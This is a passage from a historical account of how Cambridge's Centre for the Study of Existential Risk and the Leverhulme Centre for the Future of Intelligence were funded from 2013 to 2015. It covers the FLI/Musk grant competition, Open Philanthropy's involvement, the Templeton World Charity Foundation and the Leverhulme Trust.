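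He called the European bid a long shot from the beginning, and the next plan was smaller. By April 2014 he was preparing an application for £1.5 million to a major foundation, which he did not name. He meant to submit it in late May and expected an answer in November. According to Beckstead's notes, CSER would have used £1.5 million to £2 million to hire a full-time director, four junior researchers and a half-time administrator for three years. A suitable director might be hard to find, so Price would probably do that job himself for the first three years.

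Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want to start with much less than the full team. He thought one junior researcher working for a few years would be a poor test of the idea, and that CSER needed a full-time coordinator and at least two researchers to get going. But private donors had so far offered enough for only about two-thirds of one researcher, and the public funders had turned down the full team. The obvious next step was to approach a foundation willing to pay for something in between. Small donations were still worth asking for, because he could use them to match a foundation's money.

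The failed applications had made the founders write down a research programme before they had any researchers, and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to reuse the material with other foundations. The European bid had also given them a reason to recruit Dasgupta, who later chaired CSER's management committee. But a year and a half after the launch, CSER still had no money for research, and the applications had taken up much of the time that Tallinn, Wage and Elenowitz were paying for.

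### A famous centre with almost no staff

By August 2013 CSER's advisory board included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. Price told Hebden that the founders had filled the board with extremely well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness".

Tallinn could not have bought this publicity and political access with a larger donation. The Singularity Institute had spent several times CSER's seed money every year and had warned about the dangers of AI since long before 2012, but it had never had a week of press coverage like CSER's. It also had no one like Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a member of the House of Lords, to explain its case there. Tallinn later said he was fascinated by how cleverly Rees, whom he called a politician, balanced the "craziness" of the message against how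 it would come across.

Cambridge also gave practical help. Its humanities centre, CRASSH, agreed to host CSER and provide logistical support, and its Centre for Science and Policy offered introductions to officials. Governments began to take an interest. A German government scientific attaché approached CSER in October 2013, when it had a part-time manager and £60,000. The attaché probably would not have done so without CSER's link to Cambridge. The two sides held a meeting on existential risk in September 2014, and workshops on biotechnology and on flu research followed.

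Most of CSER's early press coverage was about killer robots, and an article in the Sunday Times annoyed people at FHI and MIRI. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist and one of CSER's first junior researchers, recalled on the anniversary panel that articles about "supermen saving the world" had appeared in her first week. She worried that other scientists would dismiss the centre as doom-mongering or a vanity project.

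Fame did not bring in money from the university either. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that people imagined the university would simply pay for a centre set up with famous people, but "that's not what happens". Rees, Price and Tallinn all had other full-time work, and much of the centre's activity was Ó hÉigeartaigh writing grant applications.

| Date | Who worked for CSER | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Nobody | Ó hÉigeartaigh, on LessWrong |
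| August 2013 | An acting manager, for part of his time | *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* |
| April 2014 | The same manager, moving from 30% to 80% of his time, and a small share of a CRASSH administrator | Beckstead |
| September 2015 | One researcher, besides management | CSER |
| August 2016 | Eight researchers | CSER |

The last two figures come from CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), which dates the centre's growth from the grants it secured in 2015. Before then CSER's output consisted of workshops, public lectures and consultations with policymakers. In April 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh said that its founders and advisers were "already having a substantial impact" through this work. He was arguing for more funding at the time, and CSER had no published research because its research programmes had not begun.

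Price claimed in 2015 that AI risk had become a much more mainstream topic over the previous two years, "partly thanks to CSER". He was right about the change, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had also come out in that time and several leading AI developers had voiced their own concerns, so CSER's share of the credit is impossible to measure. CSER had helped to make the phrase "existential risk" familiar, at very little cost to its donors.

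As late as April 2015, Hebden wrote that the centre "isn't really there, at least not as a physical place". She expected three junior researchers to be working there by summer, but hiring took longer, and in September CSER still had only one.

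## The first research grants, 2015: Elon Musk's programme and the Templeton World Charity Foundation

CSER's first two large research grants began within a month of each other in autumn 2015. One came from a competition that Elon Musk funded and FLI ran. The other came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, a Bahamas-based foundation set up by the investor John Templeton.

Musk's gift followed a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both FLI and CSER, helped to pay for the conference. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share talks without the speakers' permission. They held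 sessions on jobs, the law and how soon machines might match people.

Musk, Nick Bostrom and Tallinn spoke on the Sunday in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves faster and faster, was science or fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on the panel. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also attended. FLI credits Tallinn, CSER and itself jointly with "funding and organizational support", but CSER's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015) specifies that Tallinn provided the money and CSER helped with the organisation. CSER could hardly have done more, since it still relied on seed funding.

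That month FLI published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". DeepMind's founders signed it, as did the leaders of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk then committed $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The researchers' reputations had helped to persuade him to pay for work on AI risk, much as a software engineer's reputation had persuaded a philosopher to take the risk seriously in the Copenhagen taxi. Musk was already an adviser to CSER, so he probably needed no convincing about the risk itself, but the letter gave him reason to think that serious researchers would take the money.

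### FLI's competition

FLI opened the competition on 22 January, a week after the gift became public. It offered about $6 million of the $10 million and kept the rest for later rounds. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes two kinds of award. Small teams could ask for $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years. Groups that wanted to start a research centre on AI policy could ask for $500,000 to $1.5 million. These larger awards, which FLI called "center grants", were much smaller and shorter than the Leverhulme Trust's.

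Applicants had to work on making AI more robust or beneficial, and FLI ruled out research meant only to make it more capable. FLI expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education. Reviewers were to rate each proposal by its expected impact per dollar, and could support one that was unlikely to succeed if its potential benefit was large enough.

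FLI also wanted to fund work that other funders would not support. It told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation, the main American public funder of basic research. CSER's founders had found over two years that their subject was a poor fit for such funders.

FLI's *An International Request for Proposals*, a list of questions and answers for applicants, said that a lack of academic credentials or publications would not disqualify a lead researcher, although reviewers would take qualifications into account. This helped groups like MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, which was not affiliated with a university. Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, won a grant to study how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values.

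Applicants sent a short summary by 1 March, and outside experts, mostly professors of AI, law and economics, assessed the summaries. FLI then invited the best applicants to submit full proposals by 17 May. More experts reviewed these, and a panel met in late June to choose the winners. The money came from a donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity that pays out on the advice of whoever set it up. FLI recommended the grants, and the fund paid the researchers' institutions.

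Musk limited the round to $6 million and required FLI to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Spending it evenly was surprisingly awkward. If the panel chose $300,000 of one-year projects, for example, it had $1.7 million left in the first year for three-year projects. Those generally asked for the same amount every year, so FLI would have $300,000 it could not spend in both the second and third years, even though it was turning good applicants away.

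Musk set the programme's subject, total funding and timetable. Neither FLI's rules nor its co-funder's detailed account of the process mentions any role for him in choosing the winners.

### Open Philanthropy adds money and advice

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Holden Karnofsky had helped to start, co-funded the competition with $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy explained that the competition was the first to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and that it wanted the competition to go well. It feared that talented applicants who got nothing might lose interest in the subject. Its money also had no yearly limit, so FLI could use it for the shorter projects that did not fit Musk's timetable.

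Howie Lempel, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects, in some cases spreading one or two years of work over three. Open Philanthropy also passed on complaints from applicants. Some did not know, for example, which topics were eligible or whether they should negotiate the limit on overheads with their own universities.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a minority funder, joined the review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, and ten did. Open Philanthropy's staff believed that none of the ten would have advanced without him. Four of them won grants, so Amodei was probably responsible for about a tenth of the awards.

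Open Philanthropy had not yet given anything. It raised the possibility of a grant near the end of the first round and finalised it well after the competition was over. Its staff admitted that a major reason for considering the grant was to get more say in the process than FLI would otherwise have allowed. Open Philanthropy thus gained influence from money that FLI only hoped to receive. This influence seems to have done no harm, as Amodei knew the field and his four successful proposals still had to pass a full review.

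FLI had an incentive to make the applicants look good. It gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many strong proposals it had received, but when Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. They attributed this partly to FLI both asking them for money and advising them on how to use it.

The organisers and applicants were again closely connected. Daniel Dewey, who did much of the work of running the competition, was a researcher at FHI, which won a share of the largest grant. Five applicants had worked for FHI or were associated with it. Open Philanthropy listed these connections and thought that the panel had judged proposals on quality without favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy's own staff had friends among the applicants, so its opinion is not fully independent,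 but the use of anonymous expert reviewers makes it more believable.

### What the 37 grants produced

On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winners from nearly 300 applicants and put the total at about $7 million. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million. FLI had warned that it might cut or end multi-year grants after each annual report, which could explain the difference.

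Three of the teams studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. Others studied systems that explain their decisions, human control of autonomous weapons, and how AI would affect the economy. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, won a grant to study how a learning system can notice when it is in a situation it was not designed for.

Most of the grants were small. FLI had told finalists that they stood a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000, which let it fund more people. When Open Philanthropy's staff looked again in 2017, they were surprised that many of the three-year projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than they would expect a single graduate student to cost. Several applicants had considered withdrawing because the money did not seem worth the paperwork. Some strong proposals from leading institutions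 did disappear between the two rounds, and Open Philanthropy thought this might explain why there was so little on deep learning. In hindsight this was the programme's most serious gap, because deep learning is the technique behind today's leading AI systems.

By April 2017 the grantees had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and said it might have funded nine others itself. Another eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy added its money. After a year, six of those were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

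Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers were relabelling their existing work as AI safety without changing it. FLI had already warned applicants that it would not fund "fishing for money", its name for recasting an old research programme to fit a new call, and that it would stop funding any such work that got through. But reviewers of a proposal on, say, reliable planning software cannot easily tell whether its author would have written the same papers for another funder. Musk's gift undoubtedly drew people's attention to the subject, but it is less clear how many of them changed what they were doing.

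### The Strategic AI Research Centre

The largest award went to FHI and CSER for a joint centre on AI policy, directed by Bostrom. FLI recommended $1.5 million, the top of the range for a new centre, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gave the sum as £1 million. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) called the centre the Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, but most people involved called it the Strategic AI Research Centre. FHI researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans won two more of the 37 grants.

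The grants came at an excellent time for FHI, which a year earlier had no guaranteed grant income beyond April 2016. It now expected to become the largest institute in the world working on how to respond to machines smarter than people, and it was advertising for computer scientists and policy analysts.

The proposal, reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016), promised policies that governments and companies could adopt to reduce the long-term risks of AI. Safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place, according to the proposal, which cited nuclear fission as a case where policy had come after the technology. The centre was therefore to develop and test policies before anyone could build a superintelligent system.

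Within a year the centre had produced a paper by Bostrom on whether AI developers should share their research openly, and a draft by Toby Ord on what the development of the atomic bomb could teach people working on AI. Stuart Armstrong co-wrote "Safely Interruptible Agents", about how to build a learning system that does not learn to resist being switched off. The paper led to hundreds of press articles. The centre also held two workshops, one on controlling AI and one on policies for its responsible development.

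FHI's researchers wrote or co-wrote all three papers, and most of the people on the centre's list of continuing projects worked at FHI. Cambridge's main project on that list was setting up CFI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (December 2015) that CSER would hire a postdoctoral researcher in AI policy the following spring. The joint grant probably paid for that post, since the subject matches. In its first year, the nominally joint centre was largely a way for FHI to expand.

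Its most important result came from another of the listed projects. Carrick Flynn of FHI was helping Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, set up a research group on the global politics of AI. The group grew into the Governance of AI Program at Oxford, which Bostrom and Dafoe directed together. In March 2018 the programme published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study of China's national AI strategy. It was also studying how AI companies and governments might work together.

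The programme was slower to produce policies. Jade Leung, one of its researchers, said in about 2018 that it did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term" and that much of its work was still about framing the questions. After three years, this was disappointing compared with what the proposal had promised. But few academics were working on AI governance in 2015, and it was probably unrealistic to promise governments finished policies before anyone had done the basic research. The new research group that the grant paid for was more useful than policies written that early would have been.

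Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about the six policy and strategy projects that FLI had funded through the competition, presumably including this one. In 2017 it thought it probably would not have wanted to fund them directly, though it had not studied them in depth and said it had little confidence in this judgement.

### Three years of research money for CSER

The joint centre covered only AI, but CSER had always meant to study other dangers as well. The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) funded this work. Its public record of the grant, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, lists $2,744,668 from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, or about $915,000 a year, with Price as director. The total was roughly £1.8 million, or thirty times Tallinn's seed funding.

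The sum and the term both fit what Ó hÉigeartaigh was seeking in April 2014, so TWCF may well have been the unnamed foundation he was then preparing to approach.

TWCF's record defines extreme technological risks as threats to the human species from its own technology, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. Some of these might give very few people the power to do catastrophic harm, and AI might remove that power from human control altogether. Price's team promised to start with "a preliminary model of the components needed" to study and manage such risks, then put parts of the model into practice and improve it as they learned what worked. They also promised scientific papers, good practice for reducing the risks, and a much larger community of researchers, technologists and policymakers who understood the problem.

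The record has no targets for any of this, and it is hard to say what the "model" was. CSER called the project its "flagship research project". Its hypothesis was that studying these risks together, in one interdisciplinary centre with links to technologists and policymakers, would lead to new insights. On that reading, the model was more or less CSER itself. TWCF had made a project grant, but the project was to run a research centre and see how it went. This was far better for CSER than a grant for one narrow question, but it also made failure almost impossible to detect, because there was no second centre to compare it with.

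Neither TWCF nor CSER lists the posts the grant paid for. CSER grew from one researcher in September 2015 to eight in August 2016, and most of the money for them must have come from TWCF, whose grant was the larger of the two. The joint centre with Oxford probably paid for at least one of them.

CSER's list of related work gives a better idea of what the researchers did, but it includes too much, such as papers by people at other institutions and evidence about a British research agency that ministers proposed only after the grant had ended. The studies that best fit the promise of good practice are about how to get useful estimates from experts. Bonnie Wintle, a CSER researcher, worked with colleagues in Australia on a method in which each expert makes a private estimate, sees and discusses the others' estimates, and then makes a second private one. The organisers combine the second set.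 Expert judgement is often the only evidence about events that have never happened, such as a disaster caused by a new technology, so this was a sensible place to start.

Another team, led by Gorm Shackelford, used volunteers and machine learning to pick out relevant papers from new research for a bibliography of existential risk. Simon Beard and two co-authors wrote about how to assess existential risks. Natalie Jones and colleagues studied how British policymaking could represent future generations. Wintle and the zoologist William Sutherland helped produce yearly lists of emerging threats to wildlife, which were useful but only distantly related to human extinction.

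Few of the titles concern AI. Tallinn had hoped that people would come to CSER worried about climate change and learn to worry about AI, but the TWCF project seems to have produced plenty of research on the other risks. One reason is that AI research soon had its own funding, first from FLI and then from the Leverhulme Trust.

### John Templeton's foundations and their critics

John Templeton (1912–2008) was born in Tennessee, studied at Yale and Oxford, and made his fortune on Wall Street, where he helped pioneer funds that invest around the world. According to TWCF's *Sir John Templeton*, he moved to Nassau, in the Bahamas, in the late 1960s and became a British citizen. He believed that modern science could uncover "new spiritual information", and he set up three foundations to pay for the search: TWCF, the John Templeton Foundation and the Templeton Religion Trust. TWCF is based in Nassau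 and is not a British charity.

He also created the Templeton Prize in 1972, to honour a living person for innovation in what he saw as the spiritual side of life. Martin Rees won it in 2011, the year of the taxi ride in Copenhagen. So the Templeton foundations already knew one of CSER's founders well when the centre needed money. That probably helped, although there is no evidence that the prize led to the grant.

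TWCF says in *Our Purpose* that it supports "the spiritual search for meaning, purpose, and truth". Its charter sets out the areas it may fund, which *Core Funding Areas* explains. More than 60% of its resources go to one of them, "Big Questions" in science and religion, from cosmology to the nature of God. The others include free markets, exceptional intellectual ability, character and voluntary family planning.

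TWCF put CSER's grant under a separate heading, "Other Charitable Purposes", which also covers, for example, a scholarship scheme for students in the Bahamas. Some kinds of science proposal under "Big Questions" must explain their theological or philosophical impact. If the same rule existed in 2015, CSER's application probably did not have to meet it.

That requirement is close to what Templeton's critics object to. They have long said that his money steers science towards religion. A foundation can do this without changing any results, by making money easier to get for questions with a religious side. Scientists who need grants will then find more such questions, and religion gains some of the standing of the scientists who take the money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Donor's Divine Intervention* reported that Templeton's giving had annoyed academics who thought science and religion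 should be kept separate, as well as people who would rather have seen the money go to the poor.

The foundations' own rules give the charge some support. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles donors and campaign groups, Templeton's son became president of the John Templeton Foundation in 1995 and later required every project to include a statement of how it honoured his father's intentions. Writing such a statement at least encourages scientists to think about what Templeton would have liked.

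Templeton replied that connecting science with religion would lead to discoveries that improve people's lives, and that spiritual knowledge could help to prevent poverty and sickness. TWCF says that it does not favour one religious theme over another and holds all its research to the highest standards of evidence. This answers the suspicion that it wants to promote a particular faith or pay for bad science, but not really the complaint about steering, since Templeton said he wanted scientists to take an interest in spiritual questions.

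There is very little in CSER's work to support the critics. None of the titles CSER lists for the project, on which TWCF spent $2.7 million, is about religion. CSER's stated reasons for the research are also secular: a catastrophe would be terrible for people alive now, would take away the chance of a good future, and would harm future generations, who have no voice in politics. Templeton did count "future-mindedness" among his nineteen favourite virtues, but people don't need to be religious to want the human race to survive. A list of titles cannot rule out that someone at CSER dropped an idea that TWCF might have disliked.

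The other half of the complaint, about borrowed standing, has slightly more merit. In 2021 TWCF featured CSER in a series of promotional videos, in which Rees, the Astronomer Royal, Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh and their colleague Catherine Rhodes talked about pandemics, the environment and AI. TWCF wrote in the accompanying post, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk with the University of Cambridge* (2021), that CSER's work mattered because "big questions demand collaboration", which is how TWCF describes its own interests. TWCF benefited from having Rees in its publicity, and the videos gave a fair account of what CSER did.

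### How the conditions compared

CSER and TWCF have not published their 2015 agreement, so some of TWCF's conditions in the table come from rules it published later. These are marked.

| | FLI's competition | TWCF's grant to CSER |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Making AI more robust or beneficial | Studying and managing extreme technological risks, including AI |
| Term | Up to three years, granted one year at a time | Three years |
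| Reports | Yearly, with renewal depending on them | On a schedule in the agreement (current rules) |
| Overheads | At most 15% | Generally at most 15% of the budget (current rules) |
| Publicity | No acknowledgement required in the call, but credit for public outreach | Acknowledgement in publications |
| Disclaimer | None in the call | Opinions are the authors' own |

FLI had the narrower purpose and kept tighter control of its grants. A committee read each annual report and could stop a grant, cut it or increase it, and FLI warned that the reports were not a formality. This let FLI move money towards whatever was working, but it also meant that a university had only one year's money at a time for a three-year project. Grantees told Open Philanthropy that multi-year grants would have made it easier to plan research, hire people and get their universities to approve the posts. Musk's requirement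 to spend $2 million a year was part of the problem, although nobody had meant it to affect the research.

To keep projects to their plans, TWCF's current *Grantee Resources* requires grantees to ask permission before dropping a promised output, replacing the project director, extending the end date or spending more on travel. These rules would not have restricted CSER much, because Price's team had promised papers and good practice in such general terms that it could change direction and still deliver them.

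Both funders left Cambridge and Oxford to cover most of the overheads. The £100,000 research post described earlier has £56,000 of direct costs and £44,000 of overheads. FLI's maximum rate, applied to the direct costs, would bring in £8,400 towards those overheads.

TWCF asked for more publicity than FLI did, but FLI's donor, Musk, received more. CSER's page for the project carries an acknowledgement and disclaimer almost identical to the wording TWCF requires today, so some version of that condition must have applied then. TWCF now also asks grantees who use social media to post about their project at least once, and preferably every month. FLI's call has no such clause, but Oxford and CSER both voluntarily put Musk's name in their headlines. Open Philanthropy, which had paid for a sixth of the awards, appeared further down in Oxford's announcement.

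The disclaimer separates TWCF from what CSER's researchers write, which helps protect TWCF if one of them writes something embarrassing, but it is not evidence either way about whether TWCF influenced them. The grant's broad purpose and lack of targets are better evidence, because they left Price and his colleagues free to choose almost any topic within the field. FLI's winners had less freedom on paper, but some of them may have taken just as much in practice, as Open Philanthropy came to suspect.

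Neither funder had committed money to CSER beyond September 2018. Kumar (2016), in *Grants Timeline*, gives 31 August 2018 as the end of FLI's multi-year grants, and TWCF's money was due to stop on 30 September. When Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh started hiring researchers in 2015, they knew that the money for nearly all of them would run out in autumn 2018. TWCF did later give CSER a second grant, and it also paid for projects at CFI. But under TWCF's current rules, set out in *General Compliance*, a follow-on grant of more than $262,871 needs a firm plan to raise at least half the money from funders outside the Templeton family of foundations. If that rule already applied in 2018, CSER could not just ask TWCF to pay for another three years.

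## The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million award, 2014 to 2015

On 3 December 2015, two months after TWCF's grant to CSER began, the University of Cambridge announced a much larger grant of £10 million (just over $15 million) from the Leverhulme Trust. It would fund a new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) for ten years. CSER's research money was due to run out in 2018, while CFI's would last until about 2026.

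### A soap maker's shares

William Lever, the first Viscount Leverhulme, made his fortune from soap and died in 1925. His will left some of his Lever Brothers shares to a trust, which was to spend the income on certain trade charities and on scholarships for research and education. Lever Brothers later became part of Unilever, and the trust's shares became Unilever shares. According to the Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024* (2024), the High Court separated the two purposes in 1983. A new body took over the trade charities, and the Leverhulme Trust has dealt only with research and education since.

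At the end of 2021 the Leverhulme Trust had £3.58 billion, and it draws about 3% of its investments each year. It still counted poor performance at Unilever among the main risks to its grants. The will does not limit which subjects the trust can support, but the trustees exclude medicine because other funders already spend so much on it.

Gordon Marshall, a sociologist who had run the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), became the trust's director in 2011. In a 2013 talk at the University of Kent, he called it a "small peer review shop off Fleet Street". Fundermental's *Notes from Leverhulme Visit, October 2013* (2013), a post on a blog about research funding, records his comparison of the trust with the ESRC. The ESRC gave away about £200 million a year and handled 800 applications with 125 staff. The trust gave away £80 million a year and handled 4,000 applications with 14 staff,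 too few to have supervised research very closely.

Marshall said 96% of the trust's awards were in responsive mode. The exception was the programme grant, worth up to £1.75 million, for which the trustees chose the subject. The Research Centres competition would offer nearly six times as much and leave the subject open.

The trust judges applications by four criteria:

- **Originality:** the research does more than add to a single discipline.
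- **Importance:** it makes further research possible.
- **Significance:** it matters to people in other fields.
- **Merit:** the design is good, and the researchers and their university can carry it out.

A centre on the future of AI would do well on originality and significance. Merit was harder to show, since nobody had a tested method for studying machines that did not exist yet. But the trust also welcomes personal vision, risk and "a refreshing departure from established patterns of working", and Marshall said in Kent that it would be interested in good work that was too risky or interdisciplinary for the research councils.

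He also listed common failings. The trust had no interest in researchers' citation scores or in claims about the "impact" of their work, and it did not pay for "empire building". It did not want to be the "funder of last resort" for people the research councils had rejected. The trust calls such proposals "unfunded alphas", a term the University of Manchester quotes to its staff.

This was a problem for CSER. By its own account, its application to the European Research Council had ranked highly but was not funded, which made it more or less an unfunded alpha. The founders' old proposal for a science of existential risk was therefore what Marshall had said he did not want, and a proposal for a new centre with a new subject had a much better chance.

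Marshall had also ruled out trust funding for advocacy and policy-driven research before CFI's founders applied. They could study how governments might deal with AI, but they could not build the bid around persuading governments to act. The joint centre funded with Musk's money was better suited to that kind of work.

### The Research Centres competition

The trust launched the competition on 10 December 2014. In its January newsletter, the Leverhulme Trust (2015) offered each centre up to £10 million over ten years and asked for "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" that would transform understanding of a topic important to contemporary societies. It expected the centres to draw on several disciplines, perhaps in new combinations, and to become internationally known for their subject. Each British university could lead one bid.

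Because of the one-bid rule, every university had to hold its own contest first. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015) describes what this was like for a research officer. The officer read the trust's "somewhat scant" guidelines and gave academics a month and a half to submit three pages each. They asked whether a film-maker was a staff cost, and whether the trust would want a "hub and spoke" model, in which a lead university shares the work and the grant with partner universities.

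Someone else wanted to know what "disruptive thinking" meant. When the author rang the trust to ask, its staff were surprised by the question and said it just meant something out of the ordinary that would change how people think and work. The author read the guidelines as requiring a centre so new that it had no equivalent anywhere in the world, and also "realistic".

Ten groups applied, and a panel from across the faculties chose one by mid-March. The panel had to compare proposals that had nothing in common and guess which one the trust would like. The author then wrote to congratulate the chosen group and console the other nine, and resented having to "do the funder's work for them".

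Cambridge had to make the same choice, presumably from a longer and stronger list. It has not published the list or its reasons for picking a bid led by a philosopher. The timing was lucky, because the Puerto Rico conference, FLI's open letter and Musk's gift all came in January 2015, a few weeks after the trust launched the competition. If Cambridge kept to a similar timetable, its committee met just as people stopped seeing the subject as eccentric.

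The Leverhulme Trust (2016) named four winners:

| Centre | Director | University |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Intelligence | Huw Price | Cambridge |
| Forensic Science | Sue Black | Dundee |
| Functional Materials Design | Andrew Cooper | Liverpool |
| Climate Change Mitigation | David Beerling | Sheffield |

The Leverhulme Trust expected Price's centre to build a new field, drawing on several disciplines, to study the long-run effects of AI. The other three centres belonged mainly to the natural sciences, and apparently many of the competing bids did too. The University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*, a notice to its staff about the next competition, says that many first-round proposals crossed disciplines but were "framed primarily in physical and life science terms". The trust hoped for more from the humanities and social sciences next time. A bid that put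 philosophy first and also included computer scientists must have stood out.

Four full-sized centres would account for £40 million of the £110 million the trust awarded in 2015. According to Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*, Marshall called this commitment a "vote-of-confidence" in British researchers at a time when funding was under great pressure.

The trust has continued the competition. It had set up 13 centres by its centenary in 2025, and Times Higher Education's *£100 million investment ‘shows confidence’ in blue-sky research* reports that it plans five more, again on any topic. One of the centres it chose in 2025 is to study how human life and AI interact.

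### How CSER wrote the bid

CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) states that the proposal "was developed at CSER and CRASSH". CRASSH had hosted CSER from early on. The University of Cambridge (2015) said it had developed the proposal with Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director. Price also thanked CRASSH, saying that a proposal combining people from four universities and many disciplines could not have happened without its "vision and expertise".

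Ó hÉigeartaigh had about two years of grant applications to draw on. It is not clear who was paying for his time by the start of 2015. Tallinn's £60,000 had lasted well over a year, and the year of support from Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz would have been ending around when the competition opened.

Although CSER's staff worked on the bid, CFI was to be a separate centre. None of the founders has explained why, but the trust's rules gave them good reasons. The trust did not want to support the continuing work of established groups. It also excluded medical research, and CSER studied engineered diseases. In the second round, it would not accept a centre that duplicated existing work on a similar scale. Beckie Smith, a journalist who interviewed Marshall about that round, called this condition critical, and the Kent blogger had understood the first round in much the same way. A centre devoted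 to AI avoided the first two problems, but duplication remained a problem because Oxford already had FHI.

The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) described FHI as already the largest institute of its kind in the world. A reviewer could have asked why the trust should pay Cambridge £10 million to compete with it. Making FHI a partner, with Nick Bostrom leading one of the spokes, largely removed that objection.

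The arrangement also suited Bostrom. Oxford could submit only one bid, so to lead one he would have had to beat every other department in the university, but he was free to join a bid led elsewhere. He said the money would let FHI "significantly further scale up" its research. FHI was also the obvious partner to ask, because Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked for Bostrom for years and the two institutes had applied for money together since 2013.

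Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, brought expertise in AI that Price's side of the project lacked. Murray Shanahan at Imperial worked on AI and robotics, and Stuart Russell at Berkeley was one of the best-known AI researchers in the world. Cambridge also had Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering who worked on machine learning and became CFI's deputy director. The involvement of these three made it harder to dismiss the centre as a group of philosophers who did not understand the technology. Berkeley also made the centre international. The trust encouraged but did not require foreign partners in the second round, and in 2016 it praised all four winners for their international collaborations.

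Price and his colleagues probably had simpler motives too. Few people in 2015 had thought hard about the long-term future of AI, and three of them worked at these universities. Still, Cambridge had to share the grant with the spokes, and the partners have not published the split.

CFI's subject was also broader than the one Tallinn had raised in the taxi. Ó hÉigeartaigh told FLI's readers that the centre would have safe and beneficial AI "at its core" and would build on the agenda from Puerto Rico. He said its remit would be wider than CSER's work on catastrophic risk and superintelligence, and would include nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. The public press release was milder and used the phrase "opportunities and challenges". It quoted Stephen Hawking's view that human-level AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, but it did not mention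 extinction.

This difference in emphasis was not dishonest, and the broader subject was easier to defend. A centre concerned only with superintelligence would have looked like a bad use of ten years' money if superintelligence turned out to be a century away, while a centre for the future of intelligence would have plenty to do either way. But the difference meant that people who wanted CFI to prevent a catastrophe and people who wanted it to study AI and society could both think the grant was meant for them.

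Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the money to create about ten postdoctoral posts at the four universities and elsewhere. He seems to have been most pleased with the grant's length. He wrote that one of the most important things CFI would do was to make this a field where talented people could expect "lasting careers". A three-year grant could not do that, because its researchers would have to start looking for their next jobs almost as soon as they had settled in.

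### The terms of the grant

Neither Cambridge nor the trust has published the agreement for CFI. Some of its terms appear in the trust's announcements at the time. Others come from the rules for all Leverhulme grant holders, or from universities' notices about later rounds of the competition. Those notices do not prove what Price signed, but they are a fair guide, since Research Professional News reported that the fourth round would run on "markedly similar lines" to the earlier ones.

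| Term | Where it appears | Does it apply to CFI? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £10 million over ten years | Trust's notices, 2015 and 2016 | Yes |
| Annual and final reports, acknowledgement in publications | Trust's annual report for 2021, for all grant holders | Yes, from 2021 at the latest |
| No overheads | Oxford's notice for the 2018 round | Almost certainly |
| At least 75% of the money for research staff | Same notice | Probably |
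| A review partway through | Same notice | Probably |
| No second centre grant, as a rule | Same notice | Probably |
| Cover for a third of a leader's post, for three years | Glasgow's briefing, 2026 | Possibly |

The reporting requirements were light. CFI had to write a report each year and another at the end, and Marshall or his successor would normally review the final report before the trustees saw it. The trust grades these reports but sets no numerical targets, because the work it funds is so varied. The final grade comes too late to affect the grant, and it matters little to a centre that cannot expect a second grant. However, the director and the host university might want money from the trust for something else, and would prefer not to have a poor grade on file.

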